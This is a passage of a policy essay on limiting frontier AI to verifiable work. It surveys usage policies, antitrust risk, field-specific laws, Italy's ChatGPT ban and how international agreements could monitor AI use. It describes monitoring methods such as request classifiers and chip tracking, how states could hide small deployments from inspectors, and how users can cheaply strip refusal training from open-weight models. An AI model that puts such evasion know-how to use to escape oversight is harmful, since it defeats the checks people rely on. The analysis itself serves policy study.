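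A developer could avoid most of what it would lose by holding the restriction alone if it made a conditional promise, as Anthropic now does with some of its safeguards. It would adopt the restriction once its main rivals did and drop it if they stopped. In the original payoff table, two binding promises of this kind remove the outcomes worth 10 and 3. Each developer then gets 8 with the restriction or 5 without it, so both prefer the restriction. But this works only if a second developer makes the same promise and each can tell whether the other is keeping it.

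## Industry norms and national law

If two rivals each promise not to sell something as long as the other doesn't, they have made a kind of agreement that American competition law often forbids. Developers can avoid that problem by adopting the same rule separately. The largest developers have already come fairly close to adopting the same rule on professional advice.

### Usage policies on professional advice

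OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from building or offering AI tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic and Google have had similar rules for longer.

| Policy | Professional advice | High-stakes decisions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Tools that advise other people need a licensed professional's involvement | No automation without human review in areas such as law, medicine, employment, credit and insurance |
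| Anthropic, September 2025 | In services for consumers, a qualified professional must review advice on law, health, finance and similar subjects before it goes out | The same review, and the customer must disclose the use of AI |
| Google, December 2024 | No deceptive claims of expertise | No automated decisions that materially harm people's rights without human supervision |

All three policies let the AI write the advice, so they are closest to a no-decision rule. None of them stops a company from asking the AI for a business strategy or a tenant from asking it about an eviction.

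OpenAI's rule has also become narrower. Its October 2025 version prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement, which could be read as covering ChatGPT's own answers. The law firm Baker Donelson explained in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that users could still ask for legal, medical and financial advice, and that the change mainly limited OpenAI's liability. The current wording applies only to people who build or offer tools for others.

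OpenAI monitors use and can cut off customers who break the policy, but it usually can't tell from a request whether a lawyer will read the answer. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such clauses as a way for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to move responsibility to users. A clause can do that even if nobody enforces it, so the similarity of the three policies is weak evidence that these companies would all turn away paying customers.

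### Insurers, customers and industry bodies

An insurer could push many firms towards the same rule without any agreement among developers. If it refused to cover advice that no lawyer had reviewed, law firms would need to arrange a review to get cover. Standard wording can spread such terms quickly. In January 2026 Verisk, whose policy forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. But a blanket exclusion applies whether or not the work was checked, so it gives a firm no extra reason to check.

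Large clients can also set terms for their outside lawyers, such as a ban on using AI to plan a case. But clients would struggle to check whether the lawyers complied, and a client that mainly wants lower bills may ask for more AI use instead.

The obvious industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the smaller developers do not belong to it. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the forum to share signs of adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. The three companies were unsure how much they could lawfully share.

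According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the forum's director, Chris Meserole, has testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation. Every member would gain from stopping that copying. They would presumably be much more nervous about discussing which paying customers to refuse.

### When rivals agree not to sell

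Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, regardless of any justification.

Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause in AI development could fall into the per se category, since rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. The restriction looks worse by this test because it would indefinitely withdraw legal and strategic advice that customers already buy from these companies.

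A court might also refuse to hear a safety defence. An association of engineers once banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

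The legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves. If each restricts its own sales under public pressure, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Felstead describes an intermediate arrangement in which each developer signs its own contract with a common auditor. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but it still ties one company's output to another's. Verification, notice and penalties would make a shared restriction more likely to last, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

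On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies on behalf of paying users across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that a coordinated slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to any company slowing down by itself.

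Public statements of support may not amount to an agreement, so the subscribers could well lose their case. People who had paid for legal help and could no longer get it from any leading developer would have a much clearer harm to show.

Officials have offered little guidance on collaboration between competitors. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in late 2024, and on 23 February 2026 asked for comments on possible new ones. In November, most of the antitrust experts quoted in U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but several wanted guidance or letters in which the agencies review a specific plan. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

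Such reviews can take months, which is too slow for a newly discovered security threat but would be tolerable for a permanent rule about what to sell. Developers that wanted a shared restriction could at least submit one to the agencies, though the review would not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

An exemption from Congress would bind them, but politicians have reacted badly to the idea. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies need not wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The FTC's chair questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as an attempt to protect their lead, according to Law360's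 *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a narrower bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), in the U.S. Senate in July, with a companion in the House. It would give developers a defence in court when they share information, help one another or coordinate delays to deal with a listed security risk. The list covers theft by hostile states, weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI, dangerous self-improvement and unauthorised access. Developers would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only for that purpose, and notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay.

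The Just Security article supports the bill, and its writers had worked on an earlier proposal for it. The article makes a good case that the bill would help with distillation, but the bill fits the restriction poorly. The list does not include bad legal or business advice. Developers might argue that unchecked advice gradually weakens human oversight, but they would have to persuade a court that this was their only reason for refusing the work and that a permanent refusal counts as a delay.

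Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop. Companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring, so the competition problem largely disappears. Such a law had no realistic prospect of passing when he wrote in June.

### Open-weight models

Even a lawful agreement among the leading developers would not bind the companies that publish open-weight models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these models, and many hosting companies rent them out. According to Just Security, users can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse certain requests, so a developer that joined the agreement and then published its weights could not enforce it.

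How far open models trail the frontier depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general index of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer gaps on narrower tests. The gap was six to seven months in cybersecurity in October, and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly in September.

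The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the lag a customer would see on an unfamiliar problem.

The gap with closed models looks small on professional work. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 1,668 Elo in July on GDPval-AA v2, which ranks models by comparing their work on common tasks in law, finance and health care. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that it trailed only the leading closed models on that ranking and beat all of them on a test of automating work across business software. On a broader index of useful tasks, it scored 57, against 60 for Claude Fable 5. Closed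 models have improved since July. The ranking also measures how a contract draft looks to a judge more than whether it will hold up in a dispute.

A norm among the leaders would therefore delay but not prevent the use of strong AI for hard-to-check work. If the lag is seven months, a law firm that can't use the newest Claude for strategy can use an open model about as good as the best closed one from seven months earlier. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, a four-month lag halves the length of task the firm's model can handle, and a seven-month lag cuts it to about 30 percent, though legal work may not follow the same curve.

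This limits both the drawbacks and the benefits of the norm. Customers lose only the frontier model's advantage over the open one, and the norm protects the public only from mistakes that the frontier model would have made and the open one does not. An open model may also give worse advice, so the norm could increase the number of bad memos if most customers switched to one.

Open models might fall further behind in the forbidden fields if the leading models refused such work. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. A developer can't copy legal strategy from a model that won't provide any. Nobody has measured how much of open models' professional skill comes from distillation.

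### Rules for particular fields

A law can bind the person who uses a model, regardless of who made the model. In January, a California lawyer will have the same duties whether a draft came from Claude or from Kimi K3.

| Rule | Duty | Enforcer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law on AI therapy | AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts | The state's professional licensing department, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation | In force since August 2025 |
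| California SB 574 | Lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI, must take reasonable steps to verify its output, and must personally verify every citation they file | The State Bar and the courts | Signed in September 2026, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, employment | Employers must assign trained people with real authority to oversee AI that helps select, promote, dismiss or monitor workers | National market surveillance authorities | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
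| EU AI Act, courts | The same kind of oversight for AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law | Data protection authorities or equivalent bodies | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

Illinois comes closest to a real prohibition because it bars companies from offering therapy by AI alone. Therapists can still use AI for notes, scheduling and similar support. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with such bans, while others had changed nothing as they waited for the law to become clearer. General chatbots not marketed as therapists mostly fall outside these laws, though many people confide in them.

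California's SB 903 would stop AI tools from making therapy decisions without a licensed professional's assessment, ban companies from marketing chatbots as therapists, and require patients' consent before a provider uses AI to record or triage them. The bill was before the Assembly's fiscal committee on 6 August. Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont have adopted similar laws, according to *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026). TechNet, which represents technology companies, objected that every county in the state is short of mental health workers and that the bill would make patients wait for one. The same objection applies to any rule that requires review by scarce experts.

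SB 574 deals with the fake citations described earlier. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, quotes the law firm Holland & Knight as saying the duty to verify covers every citation in a filing, including those from a junior colleague or an old brief. The firm suggests reasonable verification may mean the usual citation checks. A lawyer who adopted a poor strategy from an AI could pass all of these checks.

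Arbitrators face stricter rules. They may not delegate any part of their decision to generative AI, and must tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record. But it will be hard to prove that an arbitrator who read an AI's summary and agreed with it had delegated part of the decision.

The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). That margin is easier to understand because the bill restricts little, leaving lawyers free to use AI for research, drafting and discovery.

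Similarly, the EU's rules would still let a company use AI interviewers like the ones tested in the Philippines, provided that competent people oversaw them. The Act also exempts systems that only do a narrow procedural task, prepare material for a human assessment or improve work a person has already finished, unless they profile people. That exemption resembles the line between verifiable and hard-to-check work, but it depends on how much influence the AI has rather than on whether anyone can check its work. Law firms' own strategy and ordinary business planning fall outside both categories.

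Most of the other American bills have different aims. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. It lists limits on professional services as one of many categories, alongside disclosure, age checks and protection from harmful content. Michigan's SB 760, for example, has passed one chamber and would regulate what chatbots show minors and how they encourage people to keep talking, but it contains no limits on professional services. The attorney general and private plaintiffs would enforce it.

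These laws show that legislators will act field by field when they can identify a victim, such as a patient or a rejected job applicant. They have mostly required a professional to review AI's work and have not tried to keep AI out of a whole field. Hardly any rules cover strategy and management, except where managers make decisions about workers.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy briefly tried a blunter restriction. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. The authority was concerned about privacy, not unchecked work, but the sudden block created a natural experiment.

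In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared professional programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, using the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban, a loss of roughly one working day, and then recovered.

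The study shows that many people looked for a way round the ban within days. Searches for tools that bypass such blocks rose significantly, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The order applied to OpenAI, so users risked no penalty for getting round it. The study can't show what share of Italian users regained access, and some of the recovery may have come from programmers returning to older methods.

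Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found a more complicated pattern. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, and programmers now hand far more of their work to AI. A similar block today would be much more disruptive, and people would have stronger reasons to evade it. They could also turn to open-weight models, which a regulator can't shut off by ordering a single company to block access.

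Employees evade their employers' rules too. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey et al., 2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG study, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted using it in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive information into public tools. More than half had presented AI's work as their own, and two-thirds had relied on its output without checking it.

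These are self-reports, and some of the policies people broke may have been trivial. But a company that banned AI from strategy would have trouble enforcing the ban, because a manager can get a plan from a personal AI account at home and type it up at work. The ban might also reduce checking, since a manager who has to hide where a plan came from can't ask a colleague to look for the AI's usual mistakes.

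### What a licence adds

California can enforce SB 574 because it already regulates lawyers. The State Bar keeps a register of everyone allowed to practise, investigates complaints and can seek to have a lawyer suspended or disbarred. Judges see lawyers' filings, and opponents have a reason to look for errors in them.

The threat of losing a licence can deter people even when few offenders get caught. Suppose a lawyer could save time worth $40,000 a year by filing AI work unchecked, and disbarment would cost her $2 million in future earnings (both figures are invented). On average, she would lose money by skipping the checks if her chance of disbarment were above 2 percent a year. A marketing manager who saves the same amount has no licence to lose. If his only penalty were one $10,000 fine a year, he would come out ahead even if a regulator caught him every year.

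Many licensed lawyers have filed invented citations, so professional discipline has not been enough by itself. Few of them lost their licences, which makes the actual deterrent weaker than the one in the example.

A legislature could license managers, but it would have to decide what a competent manager does. Bar examiners can test whether a candidate knows contract law, but experts disagree about good strategy, so a regulator would find it hard to say that a manager had failed to review an AI's plan properly. Putting the duty on the company, as the EU does with employers, would be easier. That approach works for hiring because a rejected applicant can complain. But when a company enters the wrong market on an AI's advice, only its shareholders have much reason to complain, and they may never learn that an AI gave the advice.

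Licensing also does little for people who consult a chatbot about their own affairs, because there is no professional to discipline. Most of the guidance people get from Claude is of this kind. A regulator would have to act against the developer instead. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America is already trying something similar by suing OpenAI for practising law without a licence. If courts accepted that argument, existing law could keep unsupervised AI out of legal advice, but it would not restrict AI in management or strategy.

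## What an international agreement could verify and enforce

A licensing board can discipline a lawyer who files AI work without checking it, but no board supervises a government's strategists and intelligence analysts. If two rival states agreed to keep frontier AI out of strategy and intelligence analysis, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and would have to get it from a government with good reason to hide a breach.

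### What inspectors could find out

An inspector would have to find out where the AI chips are, whether they are training a model or running one, which model is running, and what people are asking it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describe methods for doing this. Both assume the inspected state is skilled and determined to cheat. The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each method would take to develop.

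| What the inspector must establish | Main method | Time to develop | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Registers and site inspections | Under a year | Location and number of chips |
| Whether they are training or running a model | Limits on data links between groups of chips | Under two years | Almost nothing about the work |
| Which model is running | Re-running a sample of declared work on trusted chips | One to five years | Possibly the model, its code and its data |
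| What people are asking it | A classifier that reads every request and answer | One to two years, and up to four to prove that it always runs | The text of any request it flags |

Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the start. Millions more are already in use, with no central record of them. Scher and Thiergart want states to declare these chips, inspectors to count them, and cameras to confirm that they stay in place. Later, servers around the world could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing its signed reply. A quick reply would show that the chip was near the server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could fake its location, and current chips probably don't protect their keys well enough to stop a state from extracting them.

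Searching for secret data centres would be less reliable. A cluster of 5,000 H100 chips draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts.

Inspectors could separate training from running a model by limiting how fast groups of chips exchange data. Developers train a large model on many groups at once, and after each step the groups share corrections to all of the model's parameters. Scher and Thiergart calculate the data rates for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. A group of 128 chips would need to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second during training, but only about 85 kilobytes a second to answer questions, because it would then exchange only text.

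A cheating state could compress the corrections a hundredfold and exchange them a hundredth as often, but it would still need about 13 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart suggest an illustrative limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which would let the text through but slow training about a hundredfold. Inspectors could enforce the limit with special network equipment and cameras, without seeing any code. Loading the model at that speed would take 75 days, so operators would occasionally need a faster connection.

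This is one of the most practical methods in either study, but it doesn't help much with the restriction, because a ministry is running a model whether it uses it to translate a document or to plan a blockade.

Identifying the model requires more access. The operator would declare what it had run, and inspectors would repeat a random sample of that work on chips both sides trusted. The results would have to match, which is difficult because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Baker and colleagues list six causes of this variation and a remedy for each, such as recording the random numbers the model used.

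Alternatively, the operator's own chips could sign a certificate linking each answer to a model and a request. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for this. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Why limits by subject need the content

Workload classification means inferring what kind of computing a group of chips is doing from outside measurements, such as power draw. Scher and Thiergart point out that a model looks much the same in these measurements whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity, and they treat this as an advantage. Inspectors could record measurements while the model answered harmless questions and compare later readings with them. The state would have to show inspectors its sensitive questions only if the later readings suggested a violation.

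Those are the questions that matter under the restriction. Baker and colleagues also find workload classification too coarse to enforce a ban on particular types of deployment. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes capping how fast models may run. Hardware could report a model's speed without revealing any data, but the cap would apply equally to every subject.

A person or a program therefore has to read the requests. In Scher and Thiergart's design, one country builds a classifier and the other runs it on every input and output of its own models. The classifier outputs only whether each item is permitted. The country running it can't see how it works, which makes the classifier harder to evade. A multinational committee with no outside connections could examine whatever the classifier flags.

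They argue that such a classifier could miss most forbidden requests and still work, because a violation takes many requests to be useful and inspectors need to catch only one. If it catches one forbidden request in 100 and a strategy staff sends 1,000 a day, the chance that it misses all of them on a given day is about 1 in 23,000.

False alarms would be much harder to accept. If a government sent 10 million permitted requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000, foreigners would have to read 1,000 of them a day. Many would come from work close to the forbidden subjects, such as translating intercepted messages or calculating how much fuel a fleet needs. A defence ministry would probably rather give up the AI, or leave the agreement, than show a rival that material.

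Reading the request might not show an inspector whether the work is verifiable. Translating an intercept counts as verifiable work only if someone checks the translation before relying on it, so the inspector would also have to trace how the ministry handled the translation.

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the text would cost about 0.01 percent of what it costs to process it with a large model. To protect secrets, they suggest keeping records for only a few days, or letting large organisations keep their own and produce them on request. They also consider letting people with small amounts of data declare that their data complies, since a large violation would need an implausible number of them to collude. A government's strategy staff might well qualify for that exemption.

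### Substitutes for reading the questions

Inspectors could examine a ministry's code and confirm that its system refuses strategic questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest having inspectors live on site, with little contact with home, until what they have learned is out of date, which might take months or a couple of years. But a state that holds a model's parameters can retrain it to answer such questions, so the inspectors would have to keep checking that nobody had swapped the model. They would also need to know that the ministry had no other system.

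Cryptographic records can show whether anyone has altered a log. The ministry's computers would turn each request and answer into a hash, a short code from which nobody can work out the original text, and send it to inspectors the same day. If the ministry later released the text, inspectors could check it against the hash. Two states might agree to open a random sample of their logs to inspectors after ten years. The prospect might deter officials who cared about their reputations, but the inspection would come too late to affect the crisis they had asked the AI about.

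For machine-checkable work, inspectors might not need to read anything. A sealed device on a data centre's only outgoing line could let through proofs that a trusted program accepts and block everything else. Baker and colleagues note that a few uses of computing power, such as cryptocurrency mining, can already be verified from their outputs alone. Code would be harder to verify, because a state could write a test that any text passes, so inspectors would have to read the tests. The device would also limit the data centre to machine-checkable output. On the earlier middle estimate, that limit would remove 83 percent of Claude conversations.

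People may be the best source of evidence available now. Both studies recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need no new technology. Large AI projects involve many people who might talk. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models.

If each person who knew about a violation had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be 99.8 percent in a group of 1,254 people, 76 percent in a group of 287, and 10 percent among 20 advisers to a head of government. The real figure for the advisers is probably lower, since leaders choose them for their loyalty.

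A whistleblower on a strategy staff would also have to tell a foreign body about their own country's military planning, which most states would treat as a serious crime. Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteeing asylum. Even with asylum, a planner may not know whether a request broke the rule, whereas an engineer at a secret data centre has a much clearer violation to report.

States would also keep spying on each other. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A spy might obtain a war plan that an AI wrote, but the spy's government might not be able to use it as evidence without exposing the source.

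### How small a violation could be

According to figures Scher and Thiergart cite, Llama 3.1 405B running on 16 H100 chips can read about 5,000 tokens a second or write about 1,000. Suppose each member of a strategy staff has the model read 500,000 tokens a day, about 375,000 words of reports and cables, and write 100,000, including reasoning that nobody reads. Reading and writing would take 100 seconds each, so each person would need the 16 chips for 200 seconds a day.

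A staff of 1,000 would need 200,000 seconds. An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds, so the work would need about seven sets of chips, or 111 chips. The table also shows what happens if the model needs ten times as much computing per token, and if each person also uses it ten times as much.

| Staff and use | H100 chips needed |
|---|---|
| 144 people | 16 |
| 1,000 people | 111 |
| 1,000 people, model ten times as demanding | 1,110 |
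| 1,000 people, model ten times as demanding, ten times the use | 11,100 |

Current frontier models may need more computing than Llama did, but chips and software have also become more efficient, so it is uncertain which row applies to them. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to detect activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and only the last row clearly reaches that scale. They think two of their approaches, security features inside the chips and devices that tap the data passing between them, might also detect small deployments of a frontier model, but neither is ready.

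By Scher and Thiergart's power figure, 111 chips would draw about 130 kilowatts, as much as 120 American homes. The chips would fit easily in an ordinary government building. In a declared data centre of 100,000 chips, they would be about 0.1 percent of the total, well within any likely margin of error. Operators often repeat calculations during training to save memory, which in one of Scher and Thiergart's examples makes the chips do 50 percent more operations than the operator declared.

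The smallest violation that matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If states want to stop a rival from gaining an advantage through years of better planning, occasional use may not matter much. If they fear that a leader will start a war on an AI's bad advice, one conversation could be enough to cause it, and 16 chips could run that conversation in minutes.

### A draft treaty that limits training

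Scher later worked with Abecassis and two other colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on a treaty that avoids much of this difficulty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI from becoming much more capable but let people keep using existing systems.

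The draft measures training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would have covered it. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s in one place would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

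The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or undermine verification. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without approval. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no way to make the training limits last without doing so.

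The proposed agreement would limit training because it takes thousands of expensive chips, which inspectors can find and count. The limits are low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. The proposal is also meant to preserve the benefits of existing AI. Controls on running models would have to be more invasive, according to the proposal.

But the draft says controls on use would become necessary once someone had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or do a substantial part of AI research. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic suggests that this point may be near. By the draft's reasoning, a treaty signed now might need the controls that it was meant to avoid.

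The draft mainly limits training, while the restriction limits use. Under the draft, a ministry could ask an existing model for an invasion plan but could not train a much better model. It could train that better model under the restriction, but could use it only for verifiable work. The draft is easier to verify because an inspector doesn't need to know why anyone is using the chips.

It would do little to enforce the restriction, though. By the estimate above, the 16 chips that anyone may keep unmonitored could serve 144 strategists, so seven such sets in separate buildings could serve all 1,000.

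### Treaties that regulate purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that states can sometimes verify a rule about purpose. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted use, such as farming or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. Inspectors can check for this fit even though they can't observe intentions. For example, they can ask why a pesticide factory has 50 tonnes of a chemical when it needs only a few kilograms. The treaty also limits each country to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals, for purposes such as research and medicine.

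The treaty also protects commercial secrets. Inspectors can set their instruments to report only matches with the listed chemicals, so a company does not have to reveal its other recipes. Scher and Thiergart's classifier would work similarly. But an instrument can recognise a nerve agent by its molecular structure, whereas no comparable marker separates strategic advice from a permitted summary of the same facts.

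States also found it easier to give up chemical weapons because many armies had come to doubt that the weapons were worth having, but few governments doubt the value of good strategy.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and later used chemical weapons again. Investigators could interview survivors and test samples from the sites, and in 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. If a government took forbidden strategic advice from an AI, there might be no victim or physical trace to investigate.

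The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans weapons by purpose, but it created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years. An agreement on AI in strategy would resemble this treaty more than the chemical one unless states let outsiders examine what their officials ask AI systems.

### Where diplomacy stands

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel requires little of either government beyond reporting accidents, which each would often prefer to hide. Each government can compare the other's reports with what it learns elsewhere.

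Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The two governments would have to agree on what either phrase meant before they could verify compliance with it.

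The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The commitment would amount to a ban on armed forces leaving decisions to AI, but an army could comply by having someone approve a target every minute or so. To check that people were really deciding, an inspector would need records of who approved each strike, what they saw and how long they took. Armies keep such records secret, especially during a war.

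Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and beneficial use, which would also require signatories to disclose risks and incidents and let outsiders test their systems (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), so Britain may have to negotiate without a law of its own to offer as an example.

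None of these initiatives would confine AI to verifiable work. For that, governments would have to agree on which tasks count as verifiable and then let inspectors see what their officials ask AI to do. The compact's independent checks could be a useful start if they gave governments practice in admitting outsiders, but a state can let outsiders test a model without revealing how its own staff use it.

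### Penalties and the gain from cheating first

Baker and colleagues list several responses to a serious violation. The other parties could stop complying themselves, impose sanctions or export controls, withdraw security guarantees, or attack the violator's data centres. If the evidence were ambiguous, they could first ask for an explanation, then demand a closer inspection or a temporary shutdown.

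Chips could also enforce an agreement automatically by shutting down unless their licence is regularly renewed. Baker and colleagues warn that whoever controlled the licences could use them for sabotage, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Even so, a defence ministry is unlikely to depend on chips that a group of foreign governments could switch off.

A penalty deters a state from cheating only if the expected loss exceeds what the state gains before it is caught. If inspectors have a 10 percent chance of detecting a violation each month, a cheating state can expect about ten months of benefit, rising to more than eight years if the chance is 1 percent. Small deployments and secret requests push the chance towards 1 percent, and few governments would risk a war or a collapse in trade to punish a rival for asking an AI for advice.

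States can also leave an agreement openly. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and a country without a stockpile needs time to build weapons after it leaves. Scher and colleagues worry that a state leaving their training treaty could move faster because it would still have its chips. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might delay that state by a decade or more. A state leaving the restriction would already have both the chips and the model, so it could start using the model for strategic advice the same day.

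If a state left the agreement openly, its rivals could do the same, so it would gain little if their models were about equally good. This threat could hold the agreement together as long as each state, like the developers in the earlier payoff table, preferred shared restraint to none. That works between two powers that can watch each other, but a third country outside the agreement could download an open-weight model and use it for strategy without either of them knowing.

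A state would gain most by cheating secretly for a long time, because organisations adapt to AI slowly. A government that had used AI in its planning for five years would have experienced staff and a record of which recommendations had worked. A rival that discovered this could switch on its own models within a day but would still have to train its planners to use them.
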